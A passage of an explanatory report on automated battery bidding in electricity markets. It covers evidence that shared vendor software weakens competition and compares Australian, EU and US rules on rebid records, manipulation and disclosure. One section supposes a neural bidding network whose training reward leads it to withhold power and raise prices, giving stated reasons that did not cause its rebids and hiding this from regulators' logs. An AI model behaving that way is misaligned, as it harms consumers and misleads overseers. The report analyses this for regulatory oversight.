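Suppose a new company opens battery D, with 20 MW to sell and price bands at $50 and $300. If D offers its power at $50, B can no longer profit from withholding. The operator buys 10 MW from D instead of C, the price is $50, and B earns $1,500, less than the $1,600 it would have made by bidding normally. But if the same software bids for both batteries, it could move D's power to $300 as well. The price would return to $120, and B would earn $3,600 while D earned nothing.

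Eschenbaum looked for this kind of restraint in Australian bids from April 2025 to February 2026. Public sources linked 42 of the 52 batteries studied to a software provider. Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic ran about two-thirds of the capacity of those 42.

Batteries with the same provider in the same region tended to rebid at the same times, and this tendency grew stronger after the operator published more data in July 2025. That alone doesn't show collusion, because batteries that share a forecast will react to the same new information.

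Eschenbaum therefore took power that a battery had offered just above the market price, moved it down to the market price, and recalculated the auction. If the battery's owner would have earned more, its software had passed up a profit. The test then asks whether the bid makes sense if the software also counts the profits of other companies' batteries that use the same provider:

owner's gain + λ × change in those companies' profits ≤ 0.

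A λ of 0 means the software counts only the owner's profit, and a λ of 1 means it counts the other companies' profits equally. In the example, moving D's power down to $50 would earn D $500 and cost B $2,100, so D's restraint makes sense only if λ is at least 500/2,100, or about 0.24.

For both Tesla and Fluence, the estimated λ was close to 1 when the provider controlled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price. Below 30%, the estimates showed no sign of the effect. Eschenbaum also assembled 500 comparison groups from batteries with different providers but similar capacity, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups did. The estimated cost to consumers was about $5.5 million a year.

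This is the best field evidence so far that shared software can weaken competition between batteries, but it doesn't show that anyone intended this or that the software learned it. Eschenbaum didn't see either company's code and had to estimate the value of stored energy. A shared flaw, such as holding back too much power on busy evenings, might produce a similar pattern, although the comparison groups make coincidence unlikely. Owners can also override the software, and Eschenbaum thinks they rarely do but didn't measure how often.

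### What automation improves

Bidding software lets companies run batteries without paying for a large trading team. Kelly argues this brings new owners into a market that a few large companies have long dominated. In the example, B no longer profits from withholding once D arrives, as long as D bids independently. ACER says automated trading can also reduce human error and narrow the gap between buying and selling prices.

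The estimated harm in Australia, $5.5 million, is small compared with what batteries earn. Kelly puts average earnings in 2024 at $150,000 per megawatt, which would come to about $1 billion for the batteries whose provider Eschenbaum identified. Eschenbaum considers the harm estimate conservative, and the harm could grow as companies build more batteries.

Publishing more market data has both helped and hurt. After the change in July 2025, batteries' offer prices were higher when stored energy was scarce and lower when it was plentiful, which helps save power for when it is most needed. But bids from batteries that shared a provider became more alike. AEMC staff had recommended publishing only the minimum needed for efficient bidding. Following that advice might make coordination harder, but it could bring back some of the poor bids that were common before the change.

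## What must an electricity bidder be able to show its regulator?

An Australian company that changes a bid must give the market operator a "brief, verifiable and specific" reason, whether a trader or a program made the change. The European Union and the United States don't require a reason for each bid. EU law focuses on how companies test and control their trading software, while US law focuses on whether they gave false information or manipulated the market.

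### Reasons for a rebid in Australia

The company has 500 characters for its reason and must also state when the event behind the rebid happened. In its *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2024), the AER also asks when the company learned of the event, when it decided to act, and which of four categories the reason fits: a change at the plant, a change in the operator's forecasts or dispatch, a financial change, or an error in an earlier bid. If several events led to the rebid, the company describes the most important one and adds "SL", for "see log".

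The times matter because a company must rebid as soon as practicable once it knows of the change. A battery owner who learns of a change at 5:00 and waits until 5:04 to rebid leaves rivals almost no time to respond. A program can usually act within seconds, so a gap of several minutes in its log needs explaining.

If the company rebids less than about 15 minutes before the period affected, it must also make a contemporaneous record. The record covers the conditions that led to the rebid, the company's reasons, when the event happened and when the company became aware of it. The AER expects more detail here than in the 500 characters, including every trigger if there were several, but sees the record only on request. A company can note where the information is stored instead of copying it into one document, which helps with batteries that rebid hundreds of times a day.

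The rules also ban false or misleading bids. Broadly, a company must genuinely intend to honour its bid unless conditions change. But the rules contain no general ban on asking a high price, so a company could report a real change in a forecast, rebid at once, and still withhold power to raise the price, as battery B did in the earlier example.

### What the AER expects of automated bidders

On August 5, 2026, the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) published a bulletin on automated bidding. It suggests that the record of an automated rebid include the program's instructions, the triggers for the rebid and the threshold for each trigger. If a system automatically logs the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each bidding decision, the AER considers the log a sufficient contemporaneous record. Companies that rely only on such logs must make sure the software captures and keeps everything the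 rules require.

The AER also considers it "higher risk" to send automated bids straight to the market operator if the company can't verify or adjust them, whether the software is its own or a vendor's. The AER wants the company to be able to check and change what its software does, but doesn't ask for a person to approve every bid, which would be impractical with so many bids.

Before hiring a software provider, a company should learn how the product works and make sure it can adapt the product to its own circumstances. It should then audit the service regularly and have a plan for when it fails. The AER also expects each company's bids to reflect its own equipment, portfolio and commercial aims, even if a rival uses the same provider. Eschenbaum's findings on shared software suggest that bids may not always do so.

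The bulletin has no legal force, and its suggestions about records will become binding only if the AER puts them in the Guideline. But the underlying duties are already binding, and breaching them can bring large civil penalties. A company remains responsible for an unlawful bid made by a vendor's software, and the vendor may also be liable if it was involved in the breach.

### What the AER has only proposed

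Some stricter ideas appear only in the AER's March 2026 consultation paper. One was to add "AB" to the category of every automated rebid, so that "P-AB" would mean a program had responded to a change at the plant. Neoen's objection that there is often no clear line between manual and automated bidding applies to this marker. People would also learn little about batteries from it, since software already makes the vast majority of their rebids. A code identifying the software's provider and version would be more useful, since outsiders can't always find out who supplies a battery's software.

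The AER also asked whether companies should have to certify, test, govern and record each bidding model, and certify it again after any material change. Companies would need to be able to suspend, limit or amend each model at any time. The proposal would not give the AER itself the power to suspend a model.

To suspend a model safely, a company also needs a fallback. The market operator keeps using a battery's last bid until someone replaces it, so only switching off the software could leave an outdated bid in place. Replacing that bid could be difficult overnight if no trader is on duty.

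In its submission to the consultation, the Justice and Equity Centre (2026), which represents disadvantaged consumers, argues that labelling automated bids wouldn't make collusion less likely and that the AER can't in practice monitor and process every bid. It also considers a proposed duty to have the resources needed to avoid interfering with the market's "efficiency and integrity" too vague to enforce unless the rules describe what counts as interference.

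The AER had planned to publish a new Guideline in September 2026 but postponed the revision to wait for decisions about a reform that will let household batteries and other small resources take part in the market's central dispatch. AEMO, the market operator, asked in its *Rule change requests* (2026), dated August 28, to move the main part of that reform from May 2027 to no later than November 30, 2029. The AER will reopen its consultation once the reform's rules and timetable are settled, which could be well before the reform takes effect. It has set no new date, so the October 2024 Guideline still applies.

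### What one log entry proves

Suppose a battery can deliver 20 MW and has 10 MWh stored. The current price is $90. At 17:00 its software receives a new forecast from the market operator and moves all 20 MW from a $90 price band to a $300 band for the five minutes starting at 17:05. The stated reason is "Forecast price for 17:50 up from $180 to $400 since 16:55 forecast. SL". The log might contain the following, depending on the type of software.

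| | Fixed rule | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Forecast for 5:50 rose from $180 to $400 | Forecast for 5:50 rose from $180 to $400 |
| Time of event, awareness and decision | 5:00:05, 5:00:07, 5:00:08 | 5:00:05, 5:00:07, 5:00:08 |
| Other inputs | Current price $90, 10 MWh stored | Current price $90, 10 MWh stored, and 200 more |
| Decision logic | Hold power if any forecast price in the next hour is at least $250 above the current price | Network version 14 |
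| Output | Move 20 MW from $90 to $300 | Move 20 MW from $90 to $300 |

With the fixed rule, the AER can confirm from the operator's records that the forecast rose at 5:00. The gap between the forecast and the current price grew from $90 to $310, which is above the $250 threshold. If the log contains the rule the software actually used, it proves what triggered the rebid and shows that the battery would not have rebid if the forecast had risen only to $300, because the gap would have been $210.

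The entry doesn't prove that the battery had a good reason to wait. At 20 MW, it can sell only about 1.7 MWh in five minutes, so it could have sold at 5:05 and still had 8.3 MWh left, far more than it could sell in the five minutes at 5:50. Waiting makes more sense if the operator forecast high prices for the whole half hour from 5:30 to 6:00, because the battery would then need all 10 MWh. The log should therefore include the full forecast as well as the price that triggered the rule. If the forecast was high only for 5:50, the rule may have been crude, or the owner may have wanted to raise the price at 5:05.

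The battery's own bids might also have raised the forecast, because the operator calculates its forecasts partly from bids that companies have already submitted. If the battery's owner had earlier moved its power for 5:50 to a higher price, that change could have caused some of the increase that the owner now gives as its reason. The AER would need the earlier bids for the battery and any other plants with the same owner to find out.

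The log also doesn't record why the owner chose a threshold of $250. A trader's emails might show the reason. They would support an innocent explanation if the trader tested several thresholds and picked the one that earned the most from the battery's stored energy, but would point towards withholding if the trader compared how the thresholds affected the income of the owner's wind farm.

### When a neural network chooses the bid

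The neural network's log entry records the inputs and output, but "Network version 14" doesn't explain why the model produced that output. The AER's bulletin doesn't explain what counts as "decision logic" in such a model, and its advice about triggers and thresholds suits software that follows fixed rules. In the March consultation paper, the AER discussed AI separately and described it as software that infers its outputs from its inputs. A company that uses a learned bidding model therefore can't be sure that a log of the inputs, version number and output would satisfy the AER.

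If the company has kept that version of the network and all the inputs, an investigator can test the stated reason by changing the 5:50 forecast back to $180 and running the network again. If the network still moves the 20 MW to $300, the higher forecast wasn't needed to produce the rebid, and the stated reason is wrong or at least incomplete. This could easily happen if the software automatically names whichever forecast changed most, since that forecast can be a plausible reason even when it didn't cause the rebid.

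The investigator can also look for a threshold by trying other forecasts. Suppose the network sells at $90 when the 5:50 forecast is below $270 and waits when it is higher. That threshold is nearly as informative as the fixed rule for that rebid, but it might not hold the next evening, when the battery has less charge or demand is higher.

These tests may still not reveal why the network learned to wait. Two networks could both have made this rebid even if one was rewarded in training for the battery's own profit and the other for the combined profit of the battery and the owner's wind farm. Training could reward the second network for raising the market price even when this lost the battery money. The logs and reruns could be identical for both networks, so the AER should ask to see the reward and the simulated market used in training. Companies would have to keep those records for as long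 as anyone might question the bids.

Most bidding systems seem easier to check than this because they use machine learning only for the price forecast. Their logs should contain the company's own forecast, the limits on the battery, and the profit the software expected from selling now and from waiting. An investigator could then compare the forecast with earlier ones. If the company's forecasts were accurate except when high prices would justify withholding, it would need to explain the errors.

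### What the EU requires

The EU's REMIT regulation bans insider trading and manipulation in wholesale energy markets. A 2024 revision added Article 5a, which covers trading where a computer sets some part of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. Bidding for a battery counts even if a trader sets the limits and the software chooses prices within them. Software that only sends orders to an exchange doesn't count.

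A company that uses algorithmic trading must have controls that "prevent the sending of erroneous orders", according to the regulation reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 5a Algorithmic trading* (2024). It must set trading limits, test its systems fully, monitor them, and have arrangements for dealing with failures. It must also tell its national regulator and ACER that it trades this way. The national regulator can ask for a description of its strategies, its trading parameters and its risk controls. According to ACER, companies must keep these records for five years.

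Article 5a therefore gives a regulator more information about the system than Australia's rules do, but less about a single order. For the battery above, a European regulator could ask how the company tested the network and what limits it set, but Article 5a doesn't require the company to record at 5:00 why it moved the 20 MW. Detailed order records alone can still prove some kinds of manipulation, as they did in the Spanish cases.

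Only 671 of the 21,169 participants in the EU's register, or about 3%, had declared algorithmic trading to regulators. ACER contrasts this with the widespread use of algorithms it sees in the markets. The 3% figure probably overstates under-reporting, because most registered companies don't trade on organised marketplaces. Only 2,812 did so in the first quarter of 2026. If all 671 were among them, about 24% of active companies had declared it. That still looks low for electricity trading close to delivery, where software is common.

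From October 29, 2027, companies will also have to report an identification code for the algorithm behind each transaction in standard electricity and gas contracts. Regulators could then follow one algorithm across thousands of trades, or check whether a pattern began when a company replaced its software. The code won't show why the algorithm placed an order. It could help regulators find rivals that use the same vendor's software, but presumably only if those companies report codes that regulators can link.

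Regulators also need to know who is responsible for a trading strategy. Some companies let clients send orders directly to an exchange through the company's account. The company must notify regulators that it offers this service, but ACER has found mistakes in these notifications. If a notification is wrong, an investigator might question the company about a strategy that its client designed.

### The dispute over disclosure

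Companies have reasonable grounds to keep some of this information private. If rivals knew that a battery held back its power whenever the forecast was $250 above the current price, they could plan their own bids around it. Wider access to companies' strategies could also make coordination easier. Both are reasons not to publish the rules, but they are much weaker reasons not to give them to a regulator in confidence. Neoen's complaint about the line between manual and automated bidding is also weaker under the EU's definition, which covers software that sets even one part of an order.

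A better objection is cost, since a small company that buys its bidding software may not have staff who can test a neural network or explain it to a regulator. The vendor could do most of that work once for all its customers, but each customer would still need to check the settings for its own battery.

Regulators argue that energy markets are too large to supervise without better information about the trading software. Daily transactions in Europe's wholesale energy markets rose from about one million in 2015 to more than 30 million in 2025, according to ACER. Companies also submit, change and cancel more orders for each trade than they used to. In *ACER highlights ‘balanced approach’ to regulate algo trading in energy markets*, Bulusu (2026) reports that ACER wants to keep the efficiency gains from algorithms while making sure enforcement keeps up with the speed and scale of trading.

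Investigators already have a long list of cases, so more data won't lead to more enforcement unless regulators have the staff to use it. At the end of March 2026, ACER was reviewing 453 possible breaches of REMIT, though not every suspected breach turns out to be real. Over the preceding year, it notified national regulators of 25 instances of suspicious behaviour, and those regulators published eight decisions imposing sanctions or accepting commitments.

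### What US rules require

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most wholesale electricity markets in the United States, though the main Texas market is largely outside its authority. Sellers must not give FERC, market operators or market monitors false or misleading information, or leave out important facts. A seller that does either can defend itself by showing that it took proper care to prevent the mistake.

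Suppose a faulty sensor shows an empty battery as full, and a program offers 20 MW from it. FERC wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead the operator. The owner's best defence would be records showing that it had tested the software and regularly checked the sensor, and an explanation of the network's bid would add little.

FERC needs more evidence to prove manipulation, because it must show that the company acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Its 2006 rule bans fraud in connection with wholesale electricity sales, and FERC interprets fraud to include conduct meant to obstruct a well-functioning market.

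A neural network can't have intent in the legal sense, so investigators have to look at what people knew and did. If engineers told their managers that the network had learned to raise prices by withholding power, and the managers left it running because profits were up, the engineers' report would be much stronger evidence of intent than a list of the inputs that influenced one bid.

If nobody at the company examined how the network behaved, FERC would find it harder to prove intent. It could argue that letting an untested network trade was reckless, but the company might reply that it had no reason to suspect a problem. A rule based on intent can therefore discourage companies from looking closely at their own networks. The EU's testing requirement reduces this problem, because a company that hasn't tested its network has already broken a rule.

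Each regional market that FERC regulates has a market monitor with access to the operator's data, including companies' offers. Monitors look for unusual behaviour and refer suspected violations to FERC, which can demand documents and question staff. A monitor could notice that a company withheld a battery's output whenever a particular power line was congested, even if each offer looked reasonable on its own.

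US market operators can also limit some high offers without proving intent. If a seller has too much market power, the operator can replace its offer with an estimate of the seller's costs. This could stop harm before it happens, whereas an investigation often takes years. But for a battery, the estimate should include what the stored energy could earn later, as California's does. The operator and the owner may therefore disagree about the forecast, much as they would in Australia.

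### What consumers can see and do

A household pays for a manipulated price without receiving a decision it could contest. Most households don't pay the wholesale price directly, but higher wholesale prices raise the cost of the contracts that electricity retailers buy, and retailers can pass this on in later bills. By then, nobody could trace part of a bill to what one battery did at 5:05 one evening.

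The amount per customer is also usually too small for anyone to pursue alone. Eschenbaum estimated $5.5 million a year for shared bidding software, which is about 50 cents a year each if spread evenly over roughly ten million customers.

Australia's market operator publishes companies' bids the next day, along with the short reasons for rebids. Any consumer could look up the battery in the example and find that it moved 20 MW to $300 because of a forecast, but they couldn't see the log behind "SL". If the AER asks the company for more information about the rebid, other market participants can request a copy of anything that isn't confidential, but households don't have that right.

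The AER also publishes reports on the main causes of significant price events. These are more useful to most people than the raw bids, but they may not cover withholding that raises the price slightly on many ordinary evenings. Researchers and consumer groups can look for such patterns in the public data, as Eschenbaum did.

US market operators publish offers, but they can wait up to three months to do so and usually hide the bidders' names. The delay and anonymity make it harder for competitors to coordinate, but also for outsiders to connect suspicious offers to a company. In Europe, the public can read about fines and report a suspected breach to ACER, but has no general access to the orders and strategies that regulators collect.

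Consumers have more influence as a group. In Australia, anyone can ask the AEMC to change the market rules. The Justice and Equity Centre wants the AER to propose new powers to examine a company's bids across all its power plants and to take account of how concentrated the market is. It argues that regulators can't currently tell a legitimate rebid from an illegitimate one, partly because the system is designed to examine bids one at a time. In the battery example, information about the owner's wind farm could reveal a motive missing from the log.

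In the United States, anyone can complain to FERC that a wholesale price is unjust or unreasonable, and many states have an official who represents electricity customers in such cases. Individuals can't sue under the federal law against electricity market manipulation, but FERC can recover profits from a company and have them returned to customers. In 2013, a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million to settle allegations that it had manipulated the California and Midwest markets. It neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. Electricity customers received $125 million of the settlement without having to prove how much any particular bid had cost them.
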